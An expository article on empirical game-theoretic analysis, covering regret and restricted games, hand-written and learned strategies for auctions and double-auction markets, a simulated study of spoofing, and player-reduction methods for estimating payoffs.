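# Heuristic and Reinforcement-Learned Strategies in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis

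## Games estimated from simulation, and where their strategies come from

Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) studies strategic situations that a computer program can simulate but that nobody can write down as a complete table of payoffs. The analyst picks a limited number of strategies, simulates combinations of them many times, averages the payoffs, and analyses the resulting table with standard game theory. Since about 2000, researchers have applied the method to auctions, financial markets, poker and the defence of computer networks. Its conclusions cover only the strategies in the table, so where those strategies come from affects how far to trust the results. Some analysts write them by hand from knowledge of the domain, while others train them by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning by trial and error.

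Classical game theory starts from a full description of a game's players, what each can do and know, and what each outcome is worth to them. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) observe in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, the main survey of the field, that such descriptions have proved feasible only for artificial games, such as card and board games, and for highly stylised versions of real situations.

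*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents a simulator of network defence. Devices are grouped into subnets, join and leave at random, and must complete jobs for the organisation to earn anything. The exploits come from a US government database of software vulnerabilities, and each has its own running time and chance of success. The defender knows how each machine is configured but has to investigate to learn whether an attacker has compromised it. The attacker knows which machines it has compromised but may know little about their configuration. Only the attacker knows which undisclosed exploits it can use.

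The payoffs to each side from a pair of strategies in such a game can be found only by simulating the network under both, as Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) note in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*. There are also far too many strategies to list, because each must specify an action after every possible sequence of observations. A defender who receives one of two signals at each of ten steps, and picks one of two actions each time, faces 2,046 possible signal histories and therefore has 2<sup>2046</sup> strategies, a number with 616 digits. Markets have the same problem, since a bidder in a series of auctions can make each bid depend on every earlier price.

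A simulator removes the first obstacle. It takes one strategy per player, plays the game and returns each player's payoff. The payoffs are usually noisy, so analysts average them over repeated runs. The second obstacle remains, so EGTA leaves out almost all strategies.

### Strategies, equilibria and regret

In their survey, Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders and three goods. The goods are sold one after another by sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the amount bid. Each bidder works out how much the next good would add to the value of the goods it has already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount, either 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Because the bidders are interchangeable, only the number using each fraction matters, which leaves ten combinations to simulate instead of 27. The researchers ran each combination 10,000 times. Each row below fixes the fractions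 used by a bidder's two opponents and gives the bidder's average payoff at each fraction.

| The two opponents bid | Payoff from bidding 0.3 | Payoff from bidding 0.5 | Payoff from bidding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| both 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| both 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

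A *profile* assigns one strategy to every player. Players may also randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, which is a probability distribution over strategies. The strategies with positive probability form its *support*. A player's payoff from a mixed profile is the average of their payoffs from the strategy combinations it can produce, weighted by the probability of each combination.

A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against given strategies of the other players. Against two bidders at 0.3, the best response in the table is 0.3, which earns 51.5, while 0.5 earns 44.2 and 0.7 earns 28.9. So when all three bid 0.3, none can gain by changing strategy alone. A profile with that property is a *Nash equilibrium*, and this is the only one in the table.

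*Regret* measures how far a profile falls short of equilibrium. Write $S_i$ for the set of strategies open to player $i$, $d$ for any strategy in that set to which the player might switch, $\sigma$ for a profile, $\sigma_{-i}$ for the part of it that the other players use, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff. Player $i$'s regret is then

$$\epsilon_i(\sigma) = \max_{d \in S_i}\big[u_i(d, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\big],$$

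and the regret of the profile, $\epsilon(\sigma)$, is the largest of these over all players. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each of the three bidders tosses a fair coin between 0.3 and 0.5. Against two such opponents, bidding 0.3 earns 44.5 on average and bidding 0.5 earns 40.7, so the coin-tosser earns 42.6. Switching to 0.3 for certain would bring about 1.9 more, and 1.9 is the regret of the profile.

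### Full, restricted and empirical games

That regret of 1.9 was calculated over three strategies. The auction simulator allows many others, including every other fraction and every rule that bids low on the first good because two more are coming. The *full game* includes every strategy the simulator allows (Wellman and colleagues call it the base game). The *strategy set*, written $X$, contains the strategies the analyst includes, and the *restricted game* is the full game with players limited to $X$. The restricted game's payoffs are exact but unknown. Replacing them with estimates from simulation gives the *empirical game*, the only one of the three games that the analyst can solve directly.

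Take a profile whose support lies in $X$. A player who deviates from it moves either to another strategy in $X$ or to one outside, and the most that player can gain is the larger of the best gains of each kind. Taking the largest value over players as well,

$$\epsilon^{\mathrm{full}}(\sigma) = \max\Big\{\epsilon^{X}(\sigma),\ \max_i \max_{d \in S_i \setminus X_i}\big[u_i(d, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\big]\Big\}.$$

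A profile's regret in the full game depends on its regret within the restricted game and on the outside gain, which is the best gain available from any strategy outside $X$. At an equilibrium of the restricted game, the restricted-game regret is zero, so the full-game regret equals the outside gain, or zero if every outside strategy would lower the deviating player's payoff. The table of simulated payoffs is enough to estimate the restricted-game regret, but estimating the outside gain requires searching through all the strategies the analyst left out.

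For the auction, the survey includes a small part of that search. It also reports a simulation in which one bidder at 0.4 faced two at 0.3 and earned 50.5, about one point less than the 51.5 it would have earned at 0.3. The equilibrium therefore holds against a switch to 0.4, but this simulation does not test a bidder at 0.2 or one who plans ahead for the later goods.

Enlarging the strategy set can produce an equilibrium that is further from an equilibrium of the full game. For a fixed profile, adding strategies can only raise the measured regret or leave it unchanged, because each new strategy is another chance to gain by deviating. But adding strategies can also change which profile is the equilibrium, and the new one may have more regret in the full game. Wellman and colleagues reproduce a two-player example that Jordan and co-authors devised in 2010. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and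 3 respectively, whatever the opponent does, while strategy 4 earns 4, 6, 8 and 4 against strategies 1, 2, 3 and 4. When the set contains only strategy 1, both players use it, and either could gain 3 by switching to strategy 4. Adding strategy 2 shifts the equilibrium to that strategy and raises the gain from switching to 4. Adding strategy 3 shifts the equilibrium again and raises the gain to 5. The gain falls to zero only when strategy 4 is added.

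The larger set, with strategies 1 and 2, was not worse in itself, because it still contains the profile in which both players use strategy 1. That profile still has a full-game regret of 3, but it is no longer the equilibrium. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) therefore rates a strategy set by the most robust mixture the set can support, regardless of which mixture an equilibrium solver returns.

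### Three ways an equilibrium can mislead

Noise in the payoffs is the most familiar problem. Because payoffs are estimated from finitely many runs, the empirical game can have equilibria that the restricted game lacks. Wellman and colleagues tested this on 100 random auction games with 27 profiles each. At 100 runs per profile, many of the profiles identified as approximate equilibria were spurious, and the number of spurious ones fell steadily as the runs per profile increased to 1,000.

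Lanier and colleagues use a guarantee from earlier work by Tuyls and co-authors. If every estimated payoff is within τ of the true payoff, an equilibrium of the empirical game has regret of at most 2τ in the restricted game, because the estimates can overstate the equilibrium's payoff by at most τ and understate a deviation's payoff by at most τ. Statistical bounds give the number of simulation runs needed for a given τ. Combined with the split above, the guarantee limits full-game regret to the larger of 2τ and the outside gain. More simulation reduces 2τ as far as the budget allows but doesn't affect the outside gain.

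Missing strategies are therefore a separate source of error, and one that is harder to deal with. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that there is typically no strong theoretical link between the solutions of restricted and full games, so confidence rests mostly on experiment. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) compares the two solutions directly, which is possible only in games small enough to list every strategy. On one network layout, the defender's payoff in the restricted solution differed from its payoff in the complete game by 2.1 per cent on average and 4.3 per cent at most. These differences are somewhat reassuring, but they do not measure regret, and they may arise partly because the complete game has several equilibria. The paper also notes that a defender configuration its procedure never generated might still improve on the restricted equilibrium.

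The third error comes from the simulator. Even the full game only models a real network or market, so an equilibrium with zero regret in that game may still be poor advice in practice. CyGym represents an organisation's productive work as jobs with a duration and a value, which its designers defend as a relatively simple abstraction that suffices for game-theoretic analysis. Lanier and colleagues point out that developers of faster simulators usually gain speed by leaving out detail about hosts, processes and packets, and that the analysis often needs this detail to be realistic. Adding runs or strategies does not reduce this error, and only comparison with the real system can reveal it.

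### Hand-written and learned strategies

In the first studies of this kind, the analyst chose the strategy sets. *Empirical Game Theoretic Models* (Armantier, Florens and Richard, 1998) proposed a "constrained strategic equilibrium" for games with incomplete information, computed by restricting the players' strategies and simulating the outcomes. Wellman and colleagues credit the later version by Armantier and colleagues (2000) with first stating the idea of an empirical game with a constrained strategy set.

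The earliest published game model found for the survey with payoffs estimated by simulating heuristic strategies is in Walsh's doctoral dissertation, *Market protocols for decentralized supply chain formation* (2001). Walsh simulated firms bidding in an auction that determined whether a supply chain would form and which firms would belong to it, then looked for approximate equilibria among the bidding rules he had tried. A year later, Walsh and a group of IBM researchers studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, and explicitly argued for equilibrium analysis of games estimated this way. Wellman named the approach in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006), where "empirical" distinguished it from the deductive reasoning that then prevailed in game theory.

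A *heuristic strategy* is a rule that someone writes from domain knowledge, often with adjustable parameters, such as the bidding fraction in the auction example above. These rules are easy to write and understand, and when they resemble what real participants do, the restricted game is of interest in its own right. But the analyst can miss a whole kind of behaviour. For example, every bidder in the auction table values the next good as if it were the last one it would win, and testing a hundred bidding fractions instead of three would not add a bidder who looks ahead.

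The other route is to have a computer search for strategies. In *reinforcement learning*, a program repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward. In an auction, the program could observe the bidder's own valuation and the prices so far, choose a bid, and receive as its reward the value of the goods won minus what the bidder paid. The program's rule for turning observations into actions is its *policy*, or strategy. Over many simulated games, training adjusts the policy towards actions that have brought more reward. Q-learning, one of the older methods, does this by estimating the value of each action in each situation. The analyst holds the other players' strategies fixed during training, often at an equilibrium of the current empirical game, then adds the *learned strategy* to $X$, estimates the new payoffs and solves the game again. Lanier and Vorobeychik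 used a loop like this to study Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against US infrastructure, and found that the equilibrium strategies tended to beat simple heuristic baselines.

Training a strategy against an equilibrium is a direct way to estimate the equilibrium's outside gain. If the learned strategy earns five points more than the equilibrium does, the outside gain is at least five, apart from sampling noise. A training run that finds nothing better is harder to interpret, because the equilibrium may be sound or the learner may have missed a profitable strategy. The policy's form also limits the search, since a neural network of a given design cannot represent every strategy the simulator allows.

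## Heuristic strategies written by hand

An analyst who builds a strategy set by hand starts from a rule for choosing an action, leaves one or more numbers in the rule adjustable, and then picks the settings to simulate. In the sequential auction from Wellman and colleagues, the adjustable number is the bidding fraction, $\rho$. Write $Y$ for the goods won so far, $v(Y)$ for their value to the bidder, and $j$ for the next good on sale. The marginal value of that good is

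$$\mu_j = v(Y \cup \{j\}) - v(Y),$$

and the bid is $\rho\mu_j$. Suppose one good is worth 60 to a bidder and two are worth 90. With $\rho = 0.5$, the bidder offers 30 for the first good. If it wins, a second good would add only 30, so it offers 15. If it loses, it offers 30 again.

The winner pays its own bid, so bidding the whole marginal value would leave it no profit. A bidder must therefore decide how far below that value to bid, and each permitted fraction gives one strategy. A finer grid of fractions is easy to write down, but every extra setting adds profiles to simulate. The number of strategies grows quickly when a rule has several parameters. For example, five settings for each of three parameters make 125 strategies.

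### From three bidding fractions to one

With three bidders and the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the simulated payoffs rule out every fraction except 0.3. The table below shows how much more a bidder earns at 0.3 than at each of the other two, for every pair of fractions the opponents might use.

| The two opponents bid | Advantage of 0.3 over 0.5 | Advantage of 0.3 over 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| both 0.3 | 7.3 | 22.6 |
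| 0.3 and 0.5 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 2.2 | 14.2 |
| both 0.5 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | −1.3 | 8.1 |
| both 0.7 | −1.9 | 6.0 |

One strategy *dominates* another if it earns more whatever the opponents do. Every number in the last column is positive, so 0.3 dominates 0.7 and no sensible bidder uses 0.7. At first, 0.3 does not dominate 0.5, because 0.5 earns more when one opponent bids 0.7 and the other bids 0.5 or 0.7. But if nobody uses 0.7, we can remove the three rows that contain it. In the remaining rows 0.3 always earns more than 0.5, so we can rule out 0.5 too, and everyone bids 0.3. Game theorists call this procedure iterated dominance.

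The second step is less certain than the first because it depends on an advantage of 0.1 when both opponents bid 0.5. If payoffs varied from run to run with a standard deviation of only 10, an average over 10,000 runs would have a standard error of 0.1, as large as the advantage. The profile in which all three bid 0.5 has a regret of 0.1 within this set, so it is very nearly a second equilibrium, though bidders earn only 36.8 each there instead of 51.5. Sampling error of this size would not overturn the equilibrium at 0.3, because a bidder who switches from it to 0.5 loses 7.3.

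The fraction 0.3 is the lowest in the grid, which is usually a reason to test lower settings, but the one extra fraction that Wellman and colleagues report is higher, at 0.4. Against two opponents at 0.3, it earns 50.48, well above the 47.85 predicted by interpolating between 0.3 and 0.5. The payoff therefore falls less from 0.3 to 0.4 than from 0.4 to 0.5. A parabola through the three points peaks near 0.33, at about 51.7. That curve is a guess, but it shows that a slightly better fraction could lie within even a small gap in the grid.

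The loss at 0.4 is evidence only about nearby fractions, not about bidders who look ahead. Those bidders may well do better, because this rule makes no predictions and, according to the survey, systematic studies of complex auctions have shown that predicting prices is central to good bidding rules.

The answer also changes when the auction has more bidders. With five bidders and the same rule and three settings, everyone using 0.3 is no longer an equilibrium, because each bidder earns 37.6 and one who switches to 0.5 earns 39.2. If a second bidder also switches, its own payoff rises from 32.0 to 36.3.

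### How double-auction heuristics set a price

Financial markets are perhaps the most studied application of EGTA, and most of the hand-written strategies in that work are for trading in a *continuous double auction*, where traders can post offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks) at any time. When a new order matches an earlier one, the trade happens at the earlier order's price. Unmatched orders stay in a public list called the order book.

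**Zero Intelligence.** Gode and Sunder introduced this strategy in 1993 to see how well a market would work if its traders used almost no reasoning. The trader picks a random profit to ask for and sets its price accordingly. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with three parameters. A trader who values one unit at $v$ draws a surplus $R$ at random between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, then bids $v - R$ to buy or asks $v + R$ to sell. The third parameter, a threshold $\eta$ between 0 and 1, lets the trader accept an existing offer that would yield at least the fraction $\eta$ of the surplus requested. For example, a buyer who values a unit at 100,200 and draws a surplus of 500 would normally bid 99,700. With $\eta = 0.8$, it accepts any standing ask of 99,800 or less, since that yields a surplus of at least 400. A higher surplus range suits a patient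 trader, because it brings more profit per trade but fewer trades.

**ZIP.** Zero Intelligence Plus, which Cliff published in 1997, replaces the random surplus with a profit margin that changes during trading. After each bid or ask in the market, the trader compares its own price with the latest one and with whether anyone accepted it. A seller who sees a deal above its own price raises its margin, and a seller whom others are undercutting lowers it. The trader moves its price $p$ part of the way towards a target $\tau$ near the latest quote,

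$$p \leftarrow p + \beta(\tau - p),$$

where $\beta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The full rule also carries over some momentum from earlier changes.

**Gjerstad-Dickhaut.** In this strategy, usually shortened to GD, the trader estimates the chance that an order at each price will succeed, and picks the price with the highest expected surplus. For a buyer considering price $P$, the estimate is

$$f(P) = \frac{TB(P) + A(P)}{TB(P) + A(P) + RB(P)}.$$

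Here $TB(P)$ counts recent bids at or below $P$ that led to a trade, $A(P)$ counts asks at or below $P$, and $RB(P)$ counts rejected bids at or above $P$. A bid at $P$ would probably have succeeded if lower bids did, and would probably have failed if higher bids did. The buyer then chooses the $P$ that maximises $(v - P)f(P)$. In this invented example, the buyer values the unit at 110.

| Price $P$ | $TB$ | $A$ | $RB$ | $f(P)$ | Expected surplus |
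|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 102 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 6.0 |
| 104 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 4.8 |

Wang and colleagues use a generalised trading strategy called heuristic belief learning, whose main parameter is $L$, the number of recent trades kept in memory. Because orders in their market stay open for a while, they count an unfilled order as a partial rejection at first, and as a full rejection once it has waited longer than the average time between a trader's arrivals.

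**GDX.** GD looks only at the current order. Tesauro and Bredin extended it in 2002 with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last chance to trade. If $V_n$ is the value of having $n$ chances left to buy one unit, and $V_0 = 0$, then, leaving out the discount that the full strategy applies to later trades,

$$V_n = \max_P \big[f(P)(v - P) + (1 - f(P))V_{n-1}\big].$$

With the figures above, the last chance to bid is worth 6. With two chances, bidding 100 is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6 = 8$, while bidding 102 is worth 7.5. The GDX buyer therefore bids 100 first and raises the bid to 102 only if the first fails.

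In 2008, Vytelingum, Cliff and Jennings proposed the **adaptive aggressiveness** strategy, which estimates the market's equilibrium price from recent trades. An aggressive trader gives up profit relative to that price to improve its chance of trading, while a passive one holds out for more profit. The trader adjusts its aggressiveness after each market event. Over a longer period, it also adjusts how strongly aggressiveness affects its price, based on recent price volatility.

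**Kaplan's sniping strategy** posts nothing for most of the session and lets other traders narrow the gap between the best bid and the best ask. It accepts the standing offer when the gap is small, the price is good compared with earlier trades, or time is running out. It does well as long as other traders post offers. If everyone used it, there would be no offers to accept until time pressure led someone to post one, so its performance against one set of rivals is a poor guide to whether it belongs in an equilibrium.

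A model doesn't need to include all of these strategies. Wang and colleagues point out that searching for an equilibrium among fixed settings already does part of what ZIP and its successors do during trading, since the search keeps settings that suit the market and drops the others. Partly because belief learning has few parameters to tune, they chose it to represent traders who read the order book.

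### Strategies from competitions

Kaplan wrote his strategy for a double-auction tournament at the Santa Fe Institute, and it won. Such competitions gather strategies from people who do not share the analyst's assumptions. EGTA's longest-running source of these strategies has been the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market games in which research groups entered their own programs. In its travel game, agents bought flights and hotel rooms and traded entertainment tickets. In its supply-chain game, they ran manufacturers that bought parts and sold finished computers over a simulated year.

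Researchers also used the tournament entries to study the games themselves. Wellman and colleagues report that an empirical game of procurement strategies helped explain the ruinous price cutting in the 2003 supply-chain tournament. Vorobeychik and co-authors asked whether a higher storage charge would stop agents from buying far too many parts. They solved an empirical game for each of several charges and found that a higher charge reduced the purchases but no reasonable charge eliminated the overbuying. Jordan and co-authors similarly analyzed a later game about search advertising, recalculating the equilibrium among the top tournament agents for each reserve price the search company might set.

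Tournament programs written by independent teams cover more kinds of behaviour than one analyst is likely to invent, but each team designs its program for one tournament's rules and the rivals it expects there. The programs can also take a lot of processor time to run. One simulated supply-chain game took seven hours, so filling in even a small payoff table was a large project.

### The case for and against writing strategies by hand

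Hand-written strategies need no training and usually choose an action with a little arithmetic, so the analyst can use all the available computing time to estimate payoffs. Their parameters are also easy to interpret. For example, when an equilibrium shifts from a wide surplus range to a narrow one, traders have become less patient. Because the parameters mean the same thing in every market, an analyst can change the number of traders or the information available to them and compare the results directly.

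Phelps, Marcinkiewicz and Parsons (2006), in *A Novel Method for Automatic Strategy Acquisition in N-player Non-zero-sum Games*, argue that equilibria among commonly used strategies are more plausible models of real play than the output of a standard evolutionary search. They reason that such equilibria may last for a while because no commonly known strategy can upset them, but concede that a strategy nobody has considered could still invade. The argument works only if the strategies analyzed include those that real participants use. Their example has three strategies, which they planned to replace with a larger and more representative set.

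The outcome in the same example depends heavily on tuning. Phelps and colleagues simulated twelve traders in a market that collects all offers and then executes every trade at one price. Traders could bid their true value, use GD, or use the Roth-Erev rule, which shifts gradually towards prices that have been profitable. Roth-Erev adapts during play, but it counts as a heuristic here because people wrote the rule and set its parameters. Phelps and colleagues then modelled a population in which more profitable strategies spread. From 94 per cent of random starting mixtures, everybody ended up using GD. The other 6 per cent led to a mixture of 88 per cent truthful bidding and 12 per cent Roth-Erev.

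They raised the payoffs to Roth-Erev by 5 per cent and cut those to the other two strategies by 2.5 per cent. Everyone using Roth-Erev then became an equilibrium, and 61 per cent of starting mixtures led to it. They did this to check the effect of sampling error, since they had simulated each profile only 2,000 times, but a modest improvement to the rule could have the same effect. A prediction that traders will abandon Roth-Erev may therefore reflect the parameters chosen for it. For the same reason, beating a poorly tuned heuristic is weak evidence that a new strategy is good.

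Tuning a hand-written rule cannot add a kind of behaviour that the rule lacks. Wellman and colleagues cite double-auction strategies found by automated search that outperformed earlier hand-written ones.

### Spoofing in 36 simulated markets

Wang and colleagues used a hand-written strategy set to study *spoofing*, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. Spoofing can work only on traders who read the order book, and the US futures regulator has said that many market participants do consider the balance of bids and asks there. The strategy set therefore includes both Zero Intelligence traders, which ignore the depth of the book, and belief-learning traders, which use it to set their prices.

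The researchers simulated a market in one security for 10,000 time steps. Each trader arrives about once every 200 steps, receives a noisy reading of the security's underlying value, and places an order for one unit. They varied the size of the shocks to the underlying value (three levels), the noise in the readings (three levels) and the number of traders (28 or 65), and ran each of the 18 combinations with and without a spoofer. That makes 36 games, all with the same eleven strategies:

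| Rule | Settings |
|---|---|
| Zero Intelligence, surplus range | 0–250, 0–500, 0–1,000, 0–2,000, 250–500 |
| Zero Intelligence, threshold | 0.8 only for 0–2,000; 1 only for 0–250 and 0–500; both for the other two ranges |
| Belief learning, memory in trades | 2, 3, 5, 8 |

Without a spoofer, belief learning appeared in equilibrium in most markets. With 28 traders and small shocks, between 88 and 100 per cent of traders used it. With 28 traders and large shocks, none used it unless their own readings were very noisy. This is presumably because past orders are a poor guide when the value moves sharply, and a trader with good private information needs them less.

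The spoofer keeps an order for 200 units just below the best bid and moves it whenever the best bid changes. This order never trades, because the other traders buy and sell single units, which go to the order ahead of it, and the spoofer is assumed to react instantly. Belief-learning buyers count the cancelled orders as rejected bids and conclude that they must offer more, while belief-learning sellers count them as evidence of demand. With everyone's strategy held fixed, prices rose in every market that contained belief learners. In the 28-trader markets, the belief learners together lost an average of 184, while the Zero Intelligence traders gained 19.

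A spoofer who bought a unit and later sold it at the higher price earned 206.1 on average, compared with 201.8 for the same trades without spoofing. In the 65-trader markets, the averages were 50.5 with spoofing and 46.3 without. Both gains were small but statistically significant. Prices also rose less with 65 traders. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) later tested two new spoofing strategies against a benchmark and likewise found spoofing much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in highly liquid markets, where there are plenty of orders to trade against.

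When Wang and colleagues let the traders choose again with the spoofer present, fewer used belief learning, but some still did in most markets. Spoofing therefore remained possible, and it usually reduced the traders' total surplus. Because the strategies took little computation, the researchers could also test a remedy in 24 further games, where the exchange hid the best few price levels in the order book. Hiding one or two levels helped when shocks were small or moderate, but did harm when shocks were large because the belief learners lost information they needed.

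These results depend on which rules the researchers wrote. A set with only Zero Intelligence traders would have shown no effect of spoofing. The estimated benefit of reading the order book also depends on which equilibrium is used for comparison. In the 65-trader market with small shocks and little noise, total surplus was about 43,100 when belief learning was available. When the researchers removed it, they found two equilibria, with surpluses of 42,938 and 40,779. The estimated gain from order-book information is therefore less than 1 per cent of the surplus if compared with the first equilibrium, but more than 5 per cent if compared with the second.

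Wang and colleagues tried wider surplus ranges and longer memories, and none appeared in any equilibrium, but they still call their equilibria provisional. Later in the same study, they wrote two variants of belief learning. One leaves out orders at a chosen price level, where spoof orders are likely. The other shifts the final price by a small random amount, and the useful shifts were those that made traders bid higher or ask lower. The researchers suggest that traders using the standard rule hold out too long for a good price on the current unit because the rule does not account for later chances to trade more units.

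They tested the variants in three markets with 64 traders. In the market with small shocks and noisy readings, total surplus rose from about 42,100 in the best equilibrium with standard belief learning to about 42,600 with shifted prices. Once both variants and their combination were available, standard belief learning no longer appeared in any equilibrium they found, with or without a spoofer. Extending the old grid had not revealed this, because every setting on it used the unshifted price.

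## Estimating payoffs and finding equilibria over a fixed strategy set

In the spoofing study, 65 traders choosing among eleven strategies could form more than 800 billion distinct profiles, far too many to simulate. Adding any strategy increases that number, whether a person wrote it or a learning program trained it. Simulation is usually the slowest step. Lanier and colleagues point out that solving a two-player payoff table takes milliseconds, while each entry requires many runs of the simulator.

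### Counting profiles

If each of $n$ players can use any of $|S|$ strategies, there are $|S|^n$ profiles. When the players are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters. We can then draw a profile as a row of $n$ dots, one per player, with $|S|-1$ bars separating the strategies. For four players and three strategies, ••|•|• means that two players use the first strategy and one uses each of the others. Counting the possible rows gives

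$$\binom{n+|S|-1}{n}$$

distinct profiles. The table applies both formulas to 16 traders with 14 strategies, the size of a 2009 double-auction study described later. Its last two rows use approximations with four players, which the next part explains.

| Method | Profiles to simulate with 14 strategies | Extra profiles for a fifteenth |
|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 4.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
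| Symmetry | 67,863,915 | 77,558,760 |
| Hierarchical reduction to four players | 2,380 | 680 |
| Deviation-preserving reduction to four players | 7,840 | 2,360 |

Simulating the 68 million symmetric profiles at one second each would take more than two years, and one second is rarely enough to estimate average payoffs reliably. Adding a fifteenth strategy would more than double the total time.

This explains why early strategy sets were so small. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, note that the first empirical game of a continuous double auction had 20 traders and three strategies, which makes 231 profiles. A fourth strategy would have added 1,540 more. Two-player games are much easier. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), for example, estimates its payoff table by repeatedly simulating every pair of strategies.

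### Replacing many players with a few

*Player reduction* approximates a game with many players by a game with few, each representing a group. It relies on payoffs changing smoothly with the number of players using each strategy, so that a bidder's payoff is about the same whether nine or ten rivals bid aggressively.

Wellman, Reeves and colleagues introduced *hierarchical reduction* in *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games* (2005), while preparing an entry for the Trading Agent Competition's travel game. With 35 candidate strategies and eight players, the game had 118 million profiles, and simulating each one took about two hours. Hierarchical reduction replaces the full game with a smaller one in which each player chooses a strategy for an equal-sized group of the original players. The travel game has 73,815 profiles when reduced to four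 players, each controlling two of the original eight, and 630 when reduced to two.

The weakness of this method is that a player who changes strategy in the reduced game moves a whole block of agents in the original. A Nash equilibrium requires that no single agent can gain by moving alone, and the reduced game contains no information about such moves. Wiedenbeck and Wellman give the example of agents who pay to create links in a network and benefit from being connected. If links are expensive, creating none can be an equilibrium, because one agent's links achieve little. A block of agents might build enough of a network to profit, so the reduced game would wrongly reject that equilibrium. The reduced game can also accept a false equilibrium in which everyone creates links, because a block that stopped might bring down the network and lose by it, while a single agent could stop and still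 benefit from the connections.

*Deviation-preserving reduction* avoids this by treating the player whose payoff we want as one agent and dividing the remaining agents among the other players in the small game. Suppose we reduce 25 agents to five players, two using strategy A, one using B and two using C. The table shows which mix of the 25 agents we simulate to obtain each payoff.

| Payoff needed | Agents using A | Agents using B | Agents using C |
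|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: A, B or C | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Deviation-preserving: A | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| Deviation-preserving: B | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Deviation-preserving: C | 12 | 6 | 7 |

In the second row, the player using A represents one agent, and each of its four opponents represents six. One opponent also uses A, so seven agents use A in total. If the player switches from A to B, the other 24 agents keep their strategies, so the difference in payoff is what one agent would gain by switching alone. However, one reduced profile can require several simulations. For $p$ reduced players, the total number of simulations is $|S|\binom{p+|S|-2}{p-1}$, which gives the 7,840 in the earlier table.

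The two reductions give different answers in a sealed-bid auction with a known solution. Four bidders have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each bids a fixed fraction of its value. In equilibrium, that fraction is three-quarters. The hierarchical reduction to two players gives two-thirds, because each player controls two bids and has less reason to let them compete with each other. Deviation-preserving reduction gives exactly three-quarters. Wiedenbeck and Wellman prove that this reduction always preserves equilibria in which everyone uses the same pure strategy, and never creates false ones. The guarantee doesn't extend to mixed equilibria, because opponents are still grouped into blocks whose members all play the same strategy.

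Wiedenbeck and Wellman compared the methods on games small enough to solve without reduction, using 250 random instances of each type. Deviation-preserving reduction generally found equilibria with lower regret in the original game, even when it required simulating fewer profiles. In one class of congestion games with 12 agents and six strategies, reduced to four players, the supports of its equilibria differed from the true supports by 0.10 strategies on average, compared with 1.05 for hierarchical reduction. The advantage was less consistent in a simulated credit network, where hierarchical reduction to six players came closer to the true support while using fewer profiles.

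Reducing the number of players can also discard good strategies. In the same credit network, no strategy was dominated, but many appeared to be after a reduction to two players. A reduction to four players almost entirely avoided this problem.

The approximation can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, but Wellman and colleagues cite an analysis of financial markets with up to 216 agents in which it added little regret compared with the variability of the models. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) uses the approximation to represent 25 traders by five, alongside one market maker, which leaves 7,150 profiles with ten trading strategies.

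### Finding an equilibrium and checking it

Once the table is complete, a common way to find an equilibrium is *replicator dynamics*, a rule from evolutionary biology that increases the probability of strategies earning more than average. Let $\sigma_t(s)$ be the probability of strategy $s$ at step $t$, $u_s(\sigma_t)$ its expected payoff when everyone else uses the current mixture, and $\bar u(\sigma_t)$ the average payoff of that mixture. Then

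$$\sigma_{t+1}(s) = \sigma_t(s)\big[1+\alpha\big(u_s(\sigma_t)-\bar u(\sigma_t)\big)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size. In the three-bidder auction, start from the coin toss between 0.3 and 0.5, where bidding 0.3 earns about 1.9 more than the mixture. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability of 0.3 rises to 0.59 after one step and 0.70 after two, and it continues towards 1.

Under this rule, a strategy that starts with probability zero stays at zero, so a population in which everyone bids 0.7 never changes, although a bidder could gain 7.9 by switching to 0.5. The process can also cycle without settling. Analysts therefore start it from many mixtures and calculate the regret of each result. Wellman and colleagues also recommend having another solver available.

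Checking a proposed equilibrium requires only the payoffs of the profiles it can produce and of every deviation by one player, which takes far fewer profiles than filling in the table. With the same 16 traders and 14 strategies, and no reduction, checking a profile in which everyone uses one strategy requires that profile and 13 deviations. A mixture of two strategies can produce 17 profiles, and each of the other 12 strategies adds 16 more, one for every way the remaining 15 traders can divide between the two. The total is 209 profiles, compared with 68 million for the full table. For a mixture of three strategies, the total is 1,649. An analyst can therefore find a candidate in a reduced game and check it with the original number of players, provided the candidate's support is small.

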